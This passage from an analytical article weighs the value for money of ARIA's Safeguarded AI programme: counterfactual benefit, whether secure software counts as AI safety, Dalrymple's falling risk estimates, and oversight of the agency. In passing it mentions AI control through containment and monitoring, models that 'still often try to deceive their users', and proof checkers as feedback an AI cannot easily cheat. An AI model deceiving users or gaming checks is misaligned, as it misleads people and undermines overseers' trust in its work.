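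In the row for nine-tenths, ARIA adds one year's benefit, so the row represents a programme that brings the technology forward by a year. Even if the programme were certain to succeed, it would have to bring the technology forward by more than ten weeks to repay its cost.

None of this includes the value of making a catastrophe less likely, which was Dalrymple's original reason for the programme. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost Britain one year's national income, about £3 trillion. Lowering its probability by one in 50,000 would then be worth £60m, enough to pay for the programme. Nobody could measure a change that small, though. The calculation is a good reason to spend money on AI risk, but it gives little help in choosing between projects, because it would justify almost any project with a plausible connection to the problem.

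### What would have happened without ARIA?

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the programme, but ARIA's own decisions provide some evidence. It moved the machine-learning strand's £18m into tooling because, as Dalrymple told ARIA's interviewer, he expected many of the necessary abilities "to come online soon by default". ARIA was right to drop the strand for that reason, and outsiders can be just as strict in asking whether the tooling would be built without public money.

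For ordinary software, nine-tenths may be too low. Anthropic and Zellic have verified compiled programs without ARIA's help, and published their results at about the time ARIA was starting its cybersecurity projects. Such companies have strong models, plenty of computing power and customers who want secure code. If ARIA brings verified software forward by three months instead of a year, it adds £75m, and the chance of success has to be 79% for the programme to break even.

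Nine-tenths is probably too high for some of the programme's other work. Companies have much less reason to develop a common language for models of grids and epidemics, or ways for the people who depend on a grid to agree on an acceptable risk of blackouts. Suppose a quarter of the £3bn comes from this kind of work and the rest from ordinary software. If half of the first part and 95% of the second would have arrived without ARIA, then ARIA adds about £490m and breaks even at a 12% chance of success. More than three-quarters of that £490m comes from the first kind of work.

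In this light, ARIA's turn to cybersecurity looks less clearly an improvement, because a programme can become much more likely to succeed without becoming any more useful. To use invented figures, suppose the 2024 plan for certified controllers had a 4% chance of producing £3bn of benefit that nobody else would have produced. Its expected value was £120m. If the new plan has a 40% chance of producing £3bn, but nine-tenths of that would come without ARIA, its expected value is also £120m.

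Dalrymple also argued that the tooling would help AI companies train their models. The companies want hard new tasks, he said, and a proof checker gives feedback that an AI can't easily cheat, because a proof has to cover every case instead of a list of tests. ARIA would release its tools as open source, the companies would train on them, and the resulting models would make the tools more valuable, which he called a "win-win". If this works, ARIA would speed up the companies' progress and deserve some of the credit for what they achieve. But British taxpayers would also be paying for training material that the companies would get free and could afford to make themselves.

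Terence Kealey, a former vice-chancellor of the University of Buckingham, raised a related worry about ARIA as a whole. He told Grove that its grants to companies may replace private research spending instead of adding to it, and cited German evidence that state funding can have this effect. This objection applies less to an open-source database of proofs, since a company that paid for one would share the benefit with its rivals. It applies more to the project to protect code on Android devices, because Google develops Android and could pay for the work itself.

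### Is secure software AI safety?

Another objection to the new focus is Hatfield-Dodds's view that secure software isn't really an AI safety agenda. The most persuasive reply is that a hostile state could steal even a well-behaved AI. The commenter who made this argument imagined an AI powerful enough to help slow down a dangerous race, and a thief using the stolen copy to defeat that effort. Another commenter pointed out that the argument doesn't depend on believing that superintelligence would otherwise kill everybody. Security also matters for AI control, in which developers contain and monitor a model they don't trust. Ammann describes her approach as similar, since it also tries to get useful work out of a contained AI without changing its goals.

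How far this defends ARIA's programme depends on which software the teams verify. Software that guards a model or confines an AI agent directly addresses the danger. Verified software in a water system limits the damage after an AI or a person has become hostile. Dalrymple had this in mind when he said that hardening critical systems was part of protecting the public from AI. Neither kind of software makes an AI behave better, and proofs about software can't stop an employee from selling a model to a foreign government.

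Researchers have more reason than taxpayers to care what the work is called. ARIA's mission is to fund breakthroughs that benefit everyone, and preventing hackers from poisoning the water supply would do that whatever the work was called. The label would matter if ministers treated the £59m as Britain's protection against badly behaved AI and spent less on other research into the problem. Hatfield-Dodds's point is therefore a weak argument against spending the money on cybersecurity, though it is a good reason not to count that spending as a substitute for alignment research.

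### The founder changes his mind

Dalrymple's estimate of the danger has fallen steeply. Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved* and The Cognitive Revolution give different figures.

| When he held the view | His estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | In the seventies (per cent) | The Cognitive Revolution, July 2026 |
| Before January 2026 | 40–50% | Transformer, early 2026 |
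| January 2026 | 5–8% | Transformer, early 2026 |
| July 2026 | Under 5% | The Cognitive Revolution, July 2026 |

These figures don't contradict each other, because he may have changed his mind several times. They also may not measure the same thing. Transformer's figures are for the chance of human extinction caused by AI, and the one for January assumes no further progress on alignment. The podcast's figures are for "p(doom)", a looser term for the chance that AI leads to disaster. They come from an introduction that an AI model, Fable 5, wrote for the episode, and the episode's title gives 5% instead of "under 5%".

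Dalrymple explained his reasons in a written debate with Gabriel Alfour in January 2026, *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (Dalrymple and Alfour, 2026). He argued that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models had learned a general concept of goodness instead of merely mirroring human values. He used to regard game-playing systems such as AlphaZero as strong evidence that an AI could become a brilliant strategist without becoming more moral. He still thinks this is possible, but he now believes that the most efficient way to acquire strategic skill involves learning nearly all human concepts, including goodness, and making them more coherent. He thinks this makes alignment "much much easier" than he had expected.

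Other people can't easily check his evidence. He said that existing benchmarks don't capture this quality well, but that people who have spent more than 1,000 hours with language models, as he has, can get a good sense of a new one in about two hours. He accepted that models still often try to deceive their users, and that becoming convinced by talking to them should make some people very suspicious, including his 2024 self. Alfour replied that neither people nor language models have discovered such a concept, and that the models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt. He added that spending hours with any source changes a person's associations and tastes, whether or not the source is reliable.

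Like Dalrymple, Adrià Garriga-Alonso has become more hopeful. He told Transformer that he had left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Others in the same article disagreed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected a lot to start breaking down once models were far beyond human ability. Jan Leike, who was leading alignment science at Anthropic, said that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because their models weren't really superhuman yet. He added that even if the problem is solvable, somebody still has to do the work of solving it.

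If Dalrymple is right, the programme is worth less as insurance, but this alone doesn't make it a bad purchase. Even a 5% risk is much higher than the risk of fire that people insure their houses against. If the risk of the £3 trillion catastrophe is 45%, the programme would repay its cost by removing one part in 23,000 of that risk. If the risk is 5%, the programme would have to remove one part in 2,500, which is nine times as much but still very little.

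The programme must also be useful if the danger it guards against arises, and Dalrymple's new view matters more to this question. A gatekeeper is most useful if powerful AI is untrustworthy and governments agree to keep it contained. If most AI systems deserve trust, fewer people will accept a gatekeeper's cost and limits. ARIA's cybersecurity work depends much less on whether he is right, because criminals and hostile states can misuse a perfectly obedient AI to attack a water company. Dalrymple also still sees a use for proofs. According to the podcast's introduction, he now wants trustworthy AI systems to form a coalition and prove things to one another.

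The best argument for keeping some insurance is his own advice, in the debate with Alfour, that it would be best if some people refused to engage with language models at all, in case the models mislead everyone who does. A small proof checker is a similar hedge, because conversation cannot make it accept a false proof.

His departure is weak evidence about the programme. ARIA's directors serve for limited periods, and ARIA described the handover in April 2026 as a transition after almost three years. He left to work on what he calls "Bodhitropic Alignment", which aims to make AI systems wise and caring enough to help design their own successors. That is almost the opposite of his original plan, in which nobody would need to trust the AI. But ARIA had dropped the machine-learning strand before he published his new views, citing the speed of AI progress.

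### Who checks the spending?

Public scrutiny has mostly concerned ARIA as a whole. George Freeman, a former science minister who supported the agency's creation, told Grove that ARIA must be accountable to ministers and Parliament for its strategy, criteria and performance. The Act that created ARIA lets it avoid ministerial review in its first decade. ARIA replies that it is the most transparent research funder in Britain, and for this programme it has published both theses, its funding calls and its reasons for cancelling work. Outsiders can see what ARIA decided but have much less information about whether it got good value.

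The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee questioned Kathleen Fisher in September 2026. The reported exchanges were about American investment partners and how ARIA spreads its money around the UK. Fisher told the committee that ARIA "still has to prove its existence", according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026).

Matt Clifford resigned as ARIA's chair before the hearing, after critics accused him of creating a conflict of interest by taking a senior role at Anthropic. Times Higher Education reported no connection between that role and Safeguarded AI. But Anthropic already does some of the work that ARIA is funding, so ARIA has to judge what Anthropic and its rivals would do without public money. Somebody with a stake in one of those companies would be badly placed to oversee that judgment. Fisher told the peers that she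 understood the concern, that ARIA had played no part in the decision, and that its chair must not have a conflict that impedes the agency.

The auditors gave ARIA's accounts a clean opinion, which is reassuring about its bookkeeping but doesn't show whether it chose good programmes. The National Audit Office also studies whether public bodies get value for money, but it doesn't appear to have published such a study of ARIA.

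ARIA is introducing its own measures, based on new research communities, new capabilities and the private money that follows its grants. Safeguarded AI could score well on community just for bringing category theorists and verification researchers together. Private money would be a poor measure here, because investors and AI companies are already paying for AI-written proofs and would probably have done so without ARIA.

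Kealey complained that the government had set up ARIA "without even an attempt at a cost-benefit model". For a single programme, a rough model needs only the cost, the value of success, the chance of success and the share of that value that would have come without the programme. ARIA has published the cost and a target for the value. If it also published its guesses for the other two, outsiders could argue with them, even though the guesses might well be wrong.
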